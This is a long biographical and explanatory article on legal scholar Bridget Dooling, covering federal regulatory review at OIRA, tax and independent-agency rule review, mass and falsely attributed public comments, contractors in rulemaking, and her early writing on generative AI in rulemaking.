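# Bridget C. E. Dooling: from White House regulatory review to scholarship on AI in rulemaking

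## Education and a decade reviewing federal regulations (2001–2018)

Bridget C. E. Dooling is an American legal scholar at Ohio State University who works on administrative law, which governs how government agencies act. Before becoming an academic, she spent more than ten years at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant draft regulations for the president. OIRA is part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), within the Executive Office of the President. Her recent work concerns artificial intelligence. In *Ghostwriting the Government*, Dooling (2025) argues that an official who has a duty to reason about a decision can breach it by letting someone else, or a machine, write the reasons. Her time at OIRA is relevant to that argument because OIRA analysts read agencies' reasons in draft, ask questions about them and see what the agencies change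 in response.

Dooling earned a bachelor's degree in business administration from George Washington University in 2001 and a law degree from George Mason University in 2006, according to her Ohio State faculty page, *Bridget C.E. Dooling, B.B.A., J.D*. In law school she was editor-in-chief of the Federal Circuit Bar Journal. According to a biography from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), her early jobs included a clerkship at the Labor Department for an administrative law judge, who hears disputes inside an agency. She also worked in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, the legal department of a US airline, and the economics team of an aviation trade association. The biography gives no dates for these jobs, and some may have come before her law degree.

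### How a federal rule comes about

Rulemaking is the process by which a federal agency issues a regulation that has the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets the basic procedure, and presidents have added OIRA's review on top of it. Dooling and Dudley (2019), in *Regulations & Academic Research*, laid out the opening steps in slides for a talk; Susan Dudley is a former head of OIRA. With the later steps added, the usual sequence runs as follows:

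1. Congress passes a statute that allows or requires an agency to regulate.
2. The agency drafts a proposed rule.
3. OIRA reviews the draft if the rule is "significant".
4. The agency publishes the proposal.
5. Members of the public send in comments.
6. The agency considers the comments, drafts a final rule, sends it through OIRA again if it is significant, and publishes it.
7. People whom the rule affects may challenge it in court.

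Lawyers call the public part of this process, from the proposal to the final rule, "notice and comment". An agency may skip it for "good cause", such as when it would be impracticable or unnecessary.

A published rule contains binding regulatory text and a preamble, which explains the agency's reasons and answers the comments. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In practice, final rules often run to hundreds of pages and can draw hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* notes.

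The length comes mostly from the courts. Judges check whether they can trace a rational connection between the evidence, the agency's reasoning and its decision, not whether they would have chosen the same policy, according to an essay on the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog. They also look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted, so government lawyers cannot defend a rule later with better ones. An agency has to address significant comments, so a defensible policy can fail in court because the rule's preamble did not answer a serious objection. A court can also strike down a rule if the agency gave a "contrived" reason for a decision it had already made. The federal appeals court in Washington has warned that a decision-maker who depends on badly skewed staff summaries may fail the duty to consider the comments, according to another essay on the blog.

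### Review under Executive Order 12866

Congress created OIRA through the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1980, but its role in judging regulations grew out of presidential orders. Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026), in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, trace these orders from Ronald Reagan's in 1981, which told agencies to regulate only if the economic benefits outweighed the costs, to the one Bill Clinton replaced it with in 1993. Clinton's order was in force throughout Dooling's time at OIRA and remains so.

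Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), OIRA may review only significant actions. A rule counts as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm a sector of the economy, jobs, the environment, or public health or safety. It also counts if it may conflict with another agency's action, materially change the budgetary impact of benefit programs, grants, user fees or loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues. That last ground is broad, and OIRA makes the final decision on whether a rule meets it. The agency sends OIRA a list of planned rules and marks the ones it considers significant. OIRA then has ten working days to add others.

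*Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025) describes the OIRA review process. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting administrator, wrote it for independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which were outside the review system when Dooling worked at OIRA. The agency submits a complete draft with its supporting analysis. A desk officer, the OIRA analyst who deals with that agency, circulates it to other departments that the rule would affect, White House policy councils and legal offices. These reviewers check whether the draft fits the statute and the president's priorities, and whether the analysis is coherent. OIRA passes their comments to the agency, which answers them or revises the draft. If the Labor Department objects to something in a health rule, it normally raises the point during this review and doesn't need to file a public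 comment.

OIRA can clear a draft, with or without changes, or return it to the agency for reconsideration with a written explanation. Clark describes these return letters as a last resort. The agency can also end the review by withdrawing the draft. If the head of OIRA cannot settle a dispute with an agency, the dispute goes to the president, or to the vice president acting at the president's request.

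Cost-benefit analysis is central to all of this. In a May 2019 summary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, Dooling explained that under Clinton's order, an agency should identify the problem and its importance, find the alternatives, assess the costs and benefits of each, and choose the option with the greatest net benefit to society, taking account of who gains and who loses. Every significant draft needs some assessment of this kind. For rules in the $100 million category, the agency must also quantify the effects where feasible and explain why it prefers its choice to the realistic alternatives. Under the order, benefits should "justify" costs, which leaves room for benefits that can't be given a dollar value.

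OMB's technical guidance, Circular A-4, explains the method in more detail. Analysts measure a rule's effects against a baseline, a forecast of the world without the rule. They then discount future effects at both 3% and 7% a year. A benefit of $100 ten years from now counts as about $74 today at 3%, and about $51 at 7%. Dooling has long backed the use of cost-benefit analysis, according to The Hill's *Progressives see red flags in regulatory official on Biden transition team*, which reported on objections to her role in the 2020 presidential transition. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the outlet that the government's version of the method "disfavors actions on problems that extend into the future", with climate change as the main example. The discounting arithmetic gives her criticism some support, though the criticism is at least as much about the discount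 rate as about the method.

OIRA has 90 calendar days for a normal review, or 45 if it has seen the material before and nothing important has changed. The director of OMB may extend the review once, by up to 30 days, and the agency's head may also ask for an extension, whose length the order doesn't specify. There is no minimum review period. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to regulate laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, the comment period closed on December 4, 2023, and the rule was back at OIRA by March 4, 2024. Health Law Advisor's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs* noted that OIRA could act on it at any time between then and June.

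In practice, reviews take most of the time allowed. In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Crews (2026) puts the typical length at roughly two and a half months. He counted 449 rule reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024. Of the 2025 reviews, 98 were of economically significant rules.

Outsiders can also meet with OIRA while it reviews a draft. Venable's *Don't Wait for the Comment Period* (2026), a law firm's guide for FDA-regulated companies, describes these meetings as listening sessions. They last 30 minutes, and OIRA publishes attendees' names and any documents they provide, according to OIRA's *How To Guide for E.O. 12866 Meetings*.

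### A food-safety rule under review

Dooling reviewed drafts from the FDA, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) and other agencies, according to *Bridget Dooling, JD*, a biography from the New York Society of Addiction Medicine (NYSAM). The biography doesn't name any individual rule. The example here is from the FDA in the same period, but there is no evidence that Dooling worked on it.

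In December 2010 Congress passed the Food Safety Modernization Act, which directed the FDA to make food companies prevent contamination. The FDA drafted a rule on "preventive controls" and sent it to OMB, which changed it considerably. A trade publication called the changes "too numerous to cite", according to Food Safety News' *Documents Show OMB Weakened FDA's Food Safety Rules*. One critic objected that a preventive system could not work without testing to verify it, and accused OMB of counting the wrong costs. David Acheson, a former FDA associate commissioner for foods, thought the aim had been to get the rule released with "acceptable political economics".

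These accounts of OMB's motives come from critics, and comparing two drafts cannot show whether they are right. Outsiders can make that comparison because the executive order requires an agency, after publishing a rule, to disclose what changed in substance after the draft went to OIRA and which changes OIRA suggested or recommended.

The FDA took comments on the proposal and published the final rule in September 2015 (HHS, 2016). The rule requires food facilities to have preventive controls and carry them out. The FDA had to explain and defend the final version in a preamble under its own name, whatever had been removed from the draft during review. Desk officers see up close how several offices can shape a rule that one agency must justify.

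### Shorter reviews since October 2025

The timetable has since changed for rules that loosen or repeal regulation. On October 21, 2025, Clark issued memorandum M-25-36. It sets a "presumptive maximum" of 28 days for OIRA's review of deregulatory actions that rest on a factual record, and 14 days for the repeal of "facially unlawful" rules (quoted in Regulation Writers, *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, 2025). In *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026) compare these limits with an earlier maximum of 120 days, which is the 90 days plus the 30-day extension.

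The new limits are less strict than they look. OIRA may take longer over complex rules, rules that deregulate whole sectors and rules likely to draw serious litigation. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) notes that a missed deadline does not mean approval, and the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) says the memorandum lacks the force of law. Still, two weeks is a short time to circulate a draft across the government and collect objections. Arnold & Porter expects other agencies with conflicting views to have less opportunity to press them. The firm also describes an environmental rule that OIRA finished reviewing early, and says OIRA cancelled meetings that outsiders had already requested.

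To justify faster deregulation, Clark argues that rulemaking has become "ossified" and that a repeal on purely legal grounds needs little factual record. The memorandum therefore urges agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal unlawful rules without notice and comment. The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process* (2025) introduced responses to the plan from three experts, including Dudley, who feared a loss of "analytical rigor, interagency coordination, and accountability".

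The legal objection seems stronger than the complaint about review time. In *The Trump Administration's Latest Strategy to Rush Deregulation*, Lewis argues that courts hold a repeal to the same standard as a new rule. Even when a rule is partly unlawful, an agency may have to consider the people who have relied on it and alternatives to repealing it entirely. Lewis also cites a Texas federal judge who ruled, a month before the memorandum, that an agency could not skip notice and comment just because it believed the statute compelled its rule. Under a faster review, an agency must still give reasons for its decision, but there is less time for anyone to catch a weak one.

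### Dooling's posts at OIRA

Dooling worked at OIRA as an attorney, senior policy analyst and deputy chief. NYSAM gives the last title as deputy branch chief. "Policy analyst" is another name for a desk officer, so in that post she would have worked with both an agency's draft and the rest of the government's comments on it.

She was also OMB's voting member of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies administrative procedure and recommends improvements, and later became one of its senior fellows. ACUS's interests overlap closely with Dooling's. It has urged Congress to remove or narrow several exemptions from notice and comment, according to *Administrative Procedure Act*, a chapter of its guide to the law. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are "Unbothered" By Loper Bright* (2026)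 discusses a more recent ACUS project, a draft report by the law professor Daniel Deacon on how agencies should write preambles.

While at OIRA, she taught a course on regulation at George Mason's law school, where she had studied. None of the biographies gives exact dates for her government service. According to The Hill, it began during the George W. Bush administration, which ended in January 2009, and ended early in the first Trump administration, which began in January 2017.

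## Research on regulatory review at George Washington University (2018–2023)

Dooling was a research professor at George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center from 2018 to 2023, with a courtesy appointment at the law school. Susan Dudley, the former OIRA head, founded the center. The center's *Our Community of Scholars* describes it as a hub for applied research on how regulations affect society. Its scholars write journal articles, short commentaries, and comments on agencies' proposals. In 2019, for example, Dooling praised the FDA for updating its mammography rules but pointed to lessons from what states had already done about breast-density notices. The Hill reported that the center has received money from the Charles Koch Foundation and ExxonMobil, but gave no amounts.

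Much of Dooling's research there was about rules that OIRA did not review. When she arrived, the two largest groups of these rules were tax regulations and the rules of independent agencies.

### Tax rules

The Treasury Department and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) write tax regulations together. They read a 1983 agreement with OIRA as exempting most of these rules from review, and OIRA confirmed the exemption in 1993. In *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* (2025), Dooling and Kristin Hickman, a tax and administrative law scholar at the University of Minnesota, count only 56 tax rules that went to OIRA between 1981 and 2018, and none between 1998 and 2010.

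In April 2018, Treasury and OMB (2018) signed a new agreement that narrowed the exemption. OIRA would review significant tax rules under much the same tests as other agencies' rules, but the $100 million threshold would exclude a rule's effect on tax revenue. OIRA would generally finish each review within 45 days, or within ten business days for rules under the 2017 tax law. Treasury had up to a year to start producing full cost-benefit analyses for the largest rules.

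In *OIRA's Expanded Review of Tax Regulations and Its Surprising Implications*, Dooling (2019) called the agreement "historic". It moved tax rules out of what the law professor Clint Wallace had named the "presidential tax-policy blind spot". She also saw it as a possible model for bringing independent agencies into the review system.

The advocacy group Public Citizen criticized the change, warning that President Trump could use review to turn tax guidance into political favors. In *OIRA Review for IRS Regulations Creates Unacceptable Conflicts of Interest*, its experts also said that the IRS lacked expertise in cost-benefit analysis and OIRA lacked expertise in tax. Greg Leiserson and Adam Looney objected on more technical grounds that OMB's guidance treats tax revenue as a transfer from one party to another, neither a cost nor a benefit. A rule that closes a loophole could therefore look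 bad because the analysis would count the taxpayers' extra paperwork but not the money raised.

Dooling and Hickman reply that such critics underestimate how many subjects tax rules now cover and how much choice Treasury has in writing them. Two examples in GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, give this some support:

- A statute required government agencies to report fines above $600 to the IRS, but let Treasury change the threshold. Treasury chose $50,000 and estimated that this would save the agencies $74 million a year.
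- Under a rule on investment in poorer areas, a taxpayer who gained $1 million on one property and lost $300,000 on another could defer tax on the full $1 million. Treasury's earlier proposal would have allowed $700,000. Treasury did not estimate what the change would cost in revenue.

These were policy choices, and an analysis could have informed both. But the second example also supports Leiserson and Looney, because lost revenue was the obvious thing to measure.

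Dooling and Hickman began an empirical study to find out what review had changed. In their 2022 announcement, *A Study To Evaluate OIRA Review of Treasury Regulations*, they acknowledged that they "tend to think that OIRA review produces positive results". Hickman had also worked at OIRA on implementing the 2018 agreement. They wanted a study that people on all sides could trust.

They published the results in 2025 as *Delay, Politics, and Expertise in OIRA Tax Review*. According to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Tax Review Publishes New Issue* (2026), they analyzed the preambles of every proposed, temporary and final tax regulation from 2016 through June 2023, a total of 434 documents across three administrations. They concluded that complaints about long delays and systematic politicization were "generally overblown". They also found that rules OIRA had reviewed had longer preambles on average,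 which they took as a sign that review had led Treasury to explain itself more.

GAO's figures mostly support them on delay. Between January 2017 and March 2026, OIRA took a median of 34 days to review proposed tax rules and 21 days to review final ones, so a rule that took the median time at both stages would have spent 55 days at OIRA. But some reviews took around 130 days, and OIRA met its agreed deadlines for only somewhat more than half of the 107 rules. Treasury also often briefs OIRA on complex rules before submitting them, and nobody has recorded how long that takes.

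The preamble finding is weaker evidence. OIRA reviews the significant rules, which probably need longer explanations. IRS officials also told GAO that they had added explanations to preambles because taxpayers were challenging rules in court. And longer preambles don't necessarily contain better analysis. GAO examined four major tax rules from 2020 and 2021 and found that all four compared alternatives properly, but only one gave adequate estimates of costs and benefits.

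In *Competing Narratives in OIRA Review of Tax Regulations* (2024), Hickman and Dooling separate the disputed facts from a disagreement about values. Better data would not end the argument, because one side puts specialized expertise and efficiency first and the other accountability and transparency.

The agreement has changed with each president. In June 2023, under Joe Biden, Treasury and OMB (2023) ended OIRA's review of tax rules. Hickman objected in Bloomberg Tax's *Exempting Tax Rules From White House Review Is a Step Backward* that review would have made Treasury and the IRS disclose and defend the consequences of their choices. Trump ordered the 2018 agreement reinstated in the White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), and review resumed that July. OIRA has had few tax rules to review since, because Treasury and the IRS have issued few. An agreement between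 two parts of the executive branch is as easy to cancel as it is to sign, which was also a weakness of Dooling's next proposal.

### "Bespoke" review for independent agencies

Independent regulatory agencies include the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Communications Commission and the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Congress gave many of them some protection from the president, most often by allowing the president to fire their leaders only for good cause. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order exempted these agencies from OIRA review, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order kept the exemption. In *Bespoke Regulatory Review*, a 2021 Harvard talk on her 2020 article of the same name, Dooling said she understood Clinton's choice as a political compromise. The agencies accounted for about 12% of the rules the government planned in 2019.

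Dooling found the resulting division hard to defend. The government required cost-benefit analysis for rules on air transport but not ocean transport, and for endangered species but not nuclear power plants. The line between independent agencies and the rest was also unclear. The political scientist Jennifer Selin had identified 50 features that make an agency more or less independent, and they appeared in both groups. For example, the head of the Social Security Administration had statutory protection from dismissal at the time, but the SEC's commissioners did not.

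She also thought the exemption had begun to hurt the agencies. By her account, the Supreme Court used to look for a sign that Congress wanted an agency to consider costs, but since about 2009 it has expected agencies to consider them unless the statute forbids it. Independent agencies faced this stricter test without OIRA's help. Dooling cited statistical studies suggesting that rules did better in court after OIRA had worked on them, though she noted that she was not an economist.

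Dooling said that as a desk officer she spent much of her time asking agencies to "help me understand why you made the choices that you made", rather than clashing with them. The answers filled out preambles that had been too brief or had stated conclusions without support, which suggested how review might help.

Justice Department lawyers had advised that the president could order independent agencies into the regulatory review system. No president had done so, which Dooling took as evidence of a political obstacle. She also saw practical problems. OIRA had only 50 to 60 staff, and more than a dozen agencies would join at once. It was also unclear what would happen if an agency refused to follow OIRA's advice.

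Dooling proposed that OIRA negotiate a separate written agreement with each agency. It would settle:

- who would resolve disagreements, and at what level
- how quickly review would begin, and how long each review could take
- what the agency would disclose, since open-meetings law applies to many independent agencies while OIRA works largely in private
- how the agency could leave the process and make its own decision.

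The 2018 tax agreement was one precedent. Another was an agreement with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which let the commission ask OIRA for technical advice. Dooling thought this agreement was too loose because the commission could ignore the advice.

One skeptical questioner at Harvard asked whether an agreement would raise the standard that courts applied to an agency, and whether agencies could hire their own analysts instead, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau arguably had. Dooling agreed that they could, but said it was slow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, she said, had spent many years studying how to value a statistical life and arrived at roughly OIRA's existing position. She did not really answer the question about courts. Another participant doubted that agencies would volunteer. Dooling was counting on the fear of losing in court to persuade them.

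That bet was barely tested, because on February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which put independent agencies under OIRA review all at once. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its regulation of banks. It gave agencies at most 60 days before they had to start submitting rules. Clark issued OIRA's guidance on April 17 and told agencies to comply fully by April 21. Dooling had warned against going "from zero to 60 in 30 days".

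The order also went well beyond review. It lets OMB set performance standards for the heads of independent agencies and adjust how the agencies spend their funds, and it makes the president's and attorney general's legal interpretations binding on the agencies' staff. Dooling had wanted to give agencies access to OIRA's expertise while leaving them room to disagree, but the order leaves them much less room to do so.

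The Supreme Court then removed much of the legal protection that her plan had tried to respect. On June 29, 2026, it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress could not restrict the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling overturned the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor* and allows the president to dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will. The Court separately upheld the Federal Reserve's independence (DLA Piper, *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence*, 2026).

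Dooling wanted agreed steps for resolving disputes so that a disagreement over one rule wouldn't become a constitutional fight over firing an agency's head. The president would now win that fight for most agencies. But OIRA still needs enough staff to review the extra rules, and the agencies still have to defend their analysis in court.

Congress created many of these agencies after *Humphrey's Executor* and expected them to have some independence, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes. Nielson (2026), in *The American Presidency Post-Slaughter*, asks whether Congress would have given agencies so much power if it had known that the courts would remove one limit on presidential control after another. Dooling's agreements would have avoided some of that problem by leaving Congress's limits in place.

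### Opioid treatment

Dooling also studied rules on methadone and buprenorphine, two medicines for opioid addiction. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Drug Enforcement Administration let practitioners prescribe buprenorphine by telemedicine without examining the patient in person. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration made it easier for patients to take methadone home, which spared many a daily trip to a clinic. Dooling and Laura Stanley examined whether the agencies could keep these changes after the emergency. They found that both could do so through notice-and-comment rulemaking, without a new law from Congress, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. A separate public health emergency declaration for opioids offered a longer but still temporary way to keep them. In 2023, Dooling also co-wrote two evidence reviews with Noa Krawczyk and others, one on the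 methadone changes and one on telehealth for buprenorphine. She has since joined the National Methadone Access and Quality Commission for a three-year term, according to Ohio State.

### The dispute over the Biden transition

After the 2020 election, Biden's transition team chose Dooling to help review the agencies that the new administration would take over. The Hill described her as the pick to oversee the transition at OIRA. Ohio State lists her as a member of the review teams for OMB and the National Archives. The two accounts are compatible, since OIRA is part of OMB, but Ohio State describes a less senior role.

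Progressive groups objected. Jeff Hauser, director of the Revolving Door Project, said it was surprising to see a Democrat choose someone "whose work in this space is funded by the Koch network". James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform criticized her writing on Trump's 2017 "two-for-one" order, which told agencies to repeal two rules for each new one and to offset the new rule's costs. According to The Hill, she had co-written a report with ten recommendations for strengthening the order. Goodwin called her "basically an apologist for it" and said anyone who did not categorically oppose the order should not be allowed in OIRA's parking lot.

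Dooling referred questions to the transition team, which said that she was well respected and that her values aligned with Biden's. Stuart Shapiro, a Rutgers professor who was himself affiliated with the center, said her post there was not evidence of conservative bias. Shapiro, who considers himself a progressive and had worked at OIRA before Dooling, said the center invited Democrats to all its panels. He added that OIRA was not going away, so a transition team member should work out how to make it effective.

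The report appears to be an article on how OMB counted repealed rules and calculated savings under the order. According to the center's summary, the recommendations were meant to improve the "accuracy and accountability" of that reporting. Better accounting could make such an order more credible, but it could also expose inflated claims. In a 2018 commentary, Dooling examined the savings reported for health rules and found that, apart from Medicare paperwork, they fell short of the relief Trump had promised. "Apologist" describes that work poorly, but Goodwin was more accurate in saying that Dooling had suggested improvements to the order without rejecting it.

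The funding Hauser pointed to was a possible conflict of interest, but The Hill reported no evidence that donors had influenced Dooling's conclusions. Lisa Heinzerling criticized Dooling on other grounds, saying that if Biden wanted dramatic change at OIRA, he probably wouldn't choose someone who had had "a quite traditional role" there. Dooling's research supports her point, since Dooling wanted OIRA to review more rules, while many progressives saw the office as a source of delay. The Biden administration eventually sided with the critics, at least on tax rules.

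## Public comments, contractors and the first work on generative AI (2021–2024)

While at George Washington University, Dooling also worked on two studies for ACUS, where she had once represented OMB. The first was about who writes the comments that agencies receive, and the second about who writes the rules. ChatGPT, which could draft both comments and rules, came out about six months after the second study.

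### Who writes public comments

The best-known case of mass and falsely attributed comments involved a 2017 proposal by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to repeal its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic alike. The commission received almost 22 million comments by the deadline and another three million afterwards, according to *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), the law review version of the first study. Only about 6% of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments arrived in the same second. The New York Attorney General concluded that 9.3 million used false identities and that a single submitter had sent over seven million of those.

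Dooling and six colleagues, including the political scientist Steve Balla and the law professor Michael Herz, wrote ACUS's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021). They separated three problems:

- Mass comments arrive in much larger numbers than an agency normally gets, such as thousands where it usually gets a few dozen. The team concentrated on campaigns in which an organization has people send identical or nearly identical text.
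- Computer-generated comments come from software, without a person composing the text.
- Malattributed comments carry the name of someone who did not send them. Herz coined the term for what others call fraudulent comments.

A single comment can be mass-submitted, software-generated and filed under someone else's name, but each of these raises different legal questions. Mass comments mainly burden the staff who process them. The APA invites comments from "interested persons", which leaves room to argue about whether software-generated text qualifies. Using someone else's name can harm that person and may be a crime.

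In 2020 the team interviewed staff at four agencies that write rules and at the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs Regulations.gov, the website where most agencies collect comments. The team concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time" and knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules.

They thought the way agencies read comments made them unlikely to be misled. Dooling and Mark Febrizio, a policy analyst at the Regulatory Studies Center, later explained the reasoning in *Robotic rulemaking*, an April 2023 Brookings essay. The law generally doesn't let an agency decide by public opinion, so its staff look for facts and arguments, and in Dooling and Febrizio's experience the staff work hard to confirm the facts. A million copies of "I oppose this rule" contain very little that could mislead them.

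This is convincing for form letters, but less so for comments whose value depends on who wrote them. If a comment describes how a medical device fails in use and is signed by a nurse, it matters whether that nurse exists. The evidence is also limited. The team said its interviews were not representative, and an official fooled by a fake comment would probably not know it.

ACUS adopted recommendations based on the study in June 2021. The recommendations, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), advise agencies to use software to group duplicate comments, label comments they know to be computer-generated, and let people request the removal of comments they didn't send. They also advise an agency that knowingly relies on a computer-generated or falsely attributed comment to disclose this when it publishes the final rule.

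ACUS deliberately left open how much the number of comments should matter. Randolph May, a senior fellow who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for about 15 years, supported the recommendations on that understanding. He did not want them to encourage the belief that rulemaking is a popular vote.

The volume of comments has kept growing. Marcum and Paine (2026) found in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies published an average of about 279,000 rulemaking comments a year on Regulations.gov between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. Those figures exclude comments filed with the FCC, which has its own system. A few heavily contested rules account for much of the total.

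Even the comment counts shown on Regulations.gov were unreliable until recently. Anyone who attached a file could claim to represent up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) described testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. In September 2026, GSA removed the form's question about how many people a commenter represented. The following month, ACUS requested public input on how agencies process comments.

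### Who writes the rules

Dooling worked on the second study with Rachel Augustine Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia who had also been an analyst at OIRA. Potter had started with procurement records, and in Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?* she found that between 2001 and 2021 agencies spent an average of $26 million a year on contracts for regulatory analysis and $13 million on cost-benefit studies. The true figures are probably higher, because agencies can record such work under general headings like "program management".

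The largest contractor was Tetra Tech, which received $152 million, nearly all from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). It also advertised services to help private clients comply with the EPA's water regulations. Public records described its work for the EPA's wastewater office only as "technical and administrative support".

To find out what contractors did, Dooling and Potter surveyed agencies' rulemaking contacts and interviewed 45 officials, contractors and experts. They delivered their report to ACUS in May 2022 and published the findings as *Rulemaking by Contract* (2022). Their main finding was that contractors take part in almost every aspect of rulemaking.

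Potter told Federal News Network that some agencies never used contractors for rulemaking, while others had them run surveys, review research, analyze comments and help draft the replies. Some contractors wrote the first draft of a proposed rule, including the preamble, which explains the agency's reasons.

Federal law reserves "inherently governmental" functions, including deciding what a regulation will contain, for government employees. Contractors may help develop a regulation, but the agency must supervise them closely. One agency employee told the researchers that contractors could do everything "up to pushing the big red policymaking button". The distinction between helping and deciding is hard to apply because whoever writes a first draft makes many small choices that a busy official may never revisit. Potter said that agency leaders sometimes approved a rule without knowing who had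 worked on it.

The researchers found no contractor breaking ethics rules and no concrete evidence of a firm steering a rule in its own interest. But they were not looking for wrongdoing, so this is only weak reassurance. Potter also acknowledged in the interview that she and Dooling were themselves ACUS contractors.

ACUS's *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022) recommends that agencies publish policies on contractors, make sure employees can tell who is a contractor, and check for conflicts of interest. When a contractor's work on a rule comes close to an inherently governmental function, it recommends that the agency disclose the contractor's role, and normally its name, in the preamble or the public file. It also suggests that OMB consider giving examples of tasks that agencies should not contract out.

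### "Regulatory Body Shops"

The ACUS study was mostly descriptive. In *Regulatory Body Shops*, Dooling and Potter (2024) asked which arrangements should worry people and sorted contractors into three types. The table is based on the one that legal scholar Christopher Walker reproduced in a review for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new work.

| Type | Work | Relationship with the agency | Visible inside the agency | Visible to the public |
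| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministerial contractor | Administrative tasks | Any | Medium | Low |
| Expertise contractor | A single or occasional substantive task | Short-term | High | High |
| Body shop | Many substantive tasks, sometimes administrative ones too | Long-term, embedded in the agency | Low | Low |

A firm that models a pollutant's health effects for one rule is an expertise contractor. A body shop supplies people who work inside the agency for long periods, much like its own staff. Dooling and Potter saw little risk in the first two types and concentrated on the third.

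Body-shop workers learn what an agency plans to do before the public does, but often don't have to disclose their personal interests as fully as federal employees do. Workers could use that knowledge to invest, and their firms could use it to win other clients.

Dooling and Potter also thought that body shops could weaken an agency's reasoning. They drew on the legal scholar Jon Michaels, who argued that contractors have a strong reason to adopt the priorities of the agency's political leaders because they want to be hired and kept on. Such a contractor may be slow to point out that the evidence doesn't support the policy. Civil servants also have to please their bosses, but an agency can drop a firm more easily than it can dismiss a civil servant. Courts judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave for it, and Dooling and Potter argued that heavy reliance on a body shop could therefore put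 a rule at risk under the APA.

The third danger was what they called a "doom loop". An understaffed agency hires a firm to get through a busy period. The rules keep coming out, so the agency's leaders and Congress see no problem, and nobody hires the missing staff. The temporary help becomes permanent, and the agency gradually loses the ability to write rules itself. This seems the most persuasive of the three arguments because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly.

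Dooling and Potter also argued in the article that using a body shop could weaken an agency's claim to *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. That point lapsed almost at once, because the Supreme Court ended the doctrine in June 2024. The argument about the APA does not depend on *Chevron*.

Dooling and Potter suggested that Congress or OMB could declare rule drafting inherently governmental, as OMB has already done for drafting legislation. They also wanted more disclosure about contracts, and other ways for agencies to build capacity. A ban on contractors drafting rules would be clearer than the present line between drafting a rule and deciding its content. But Dooling and Potter accepted that some agencies use contract workers because they are short of staff, which a ban wouldn't fix.

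### "Robotic Rulemaking"

*Robotic Rulemaking* applied both lines of research to generative AI. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), which developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. To answer a request, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Dooling and Febrizio stressed that an LLM is not an encyclopedia and can produce convincing text that is entirely untrue. When Balla asked ChatGPT for his own biography, it placed him at the wrong university and credited him with a book he hadn't written.

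The essay describes ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, when it had about 100 million users, no internet connection, and training data that ended in 2021.

#### Comments from the public

Dooling and Febrizio began with a simple example: someone could ask ChatGPT to write a comment to the Consumer Product Safety Commission supporting its proposed rule on fireworks. A better request would add a reason, such as that fireworks can be traumatic for small children and pets, and the model would turn it into an organized comment. They saw this as a benefit because few people outside organized interests know what a persuasive comment looks like.

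The second request includes the person's own reason, while the first gives only a position and leaves the model to supply the reasons, so the agency may learn little about what that person knows or thinks. Dooling and Febrizio showed how easily this can happen by asking ChatGPT for comments on a Labor Department proposal. It wrote several paragraphs against the proposal that resembled a mass-campaign letter, then reversed the argument when they asked for a supportive comment.

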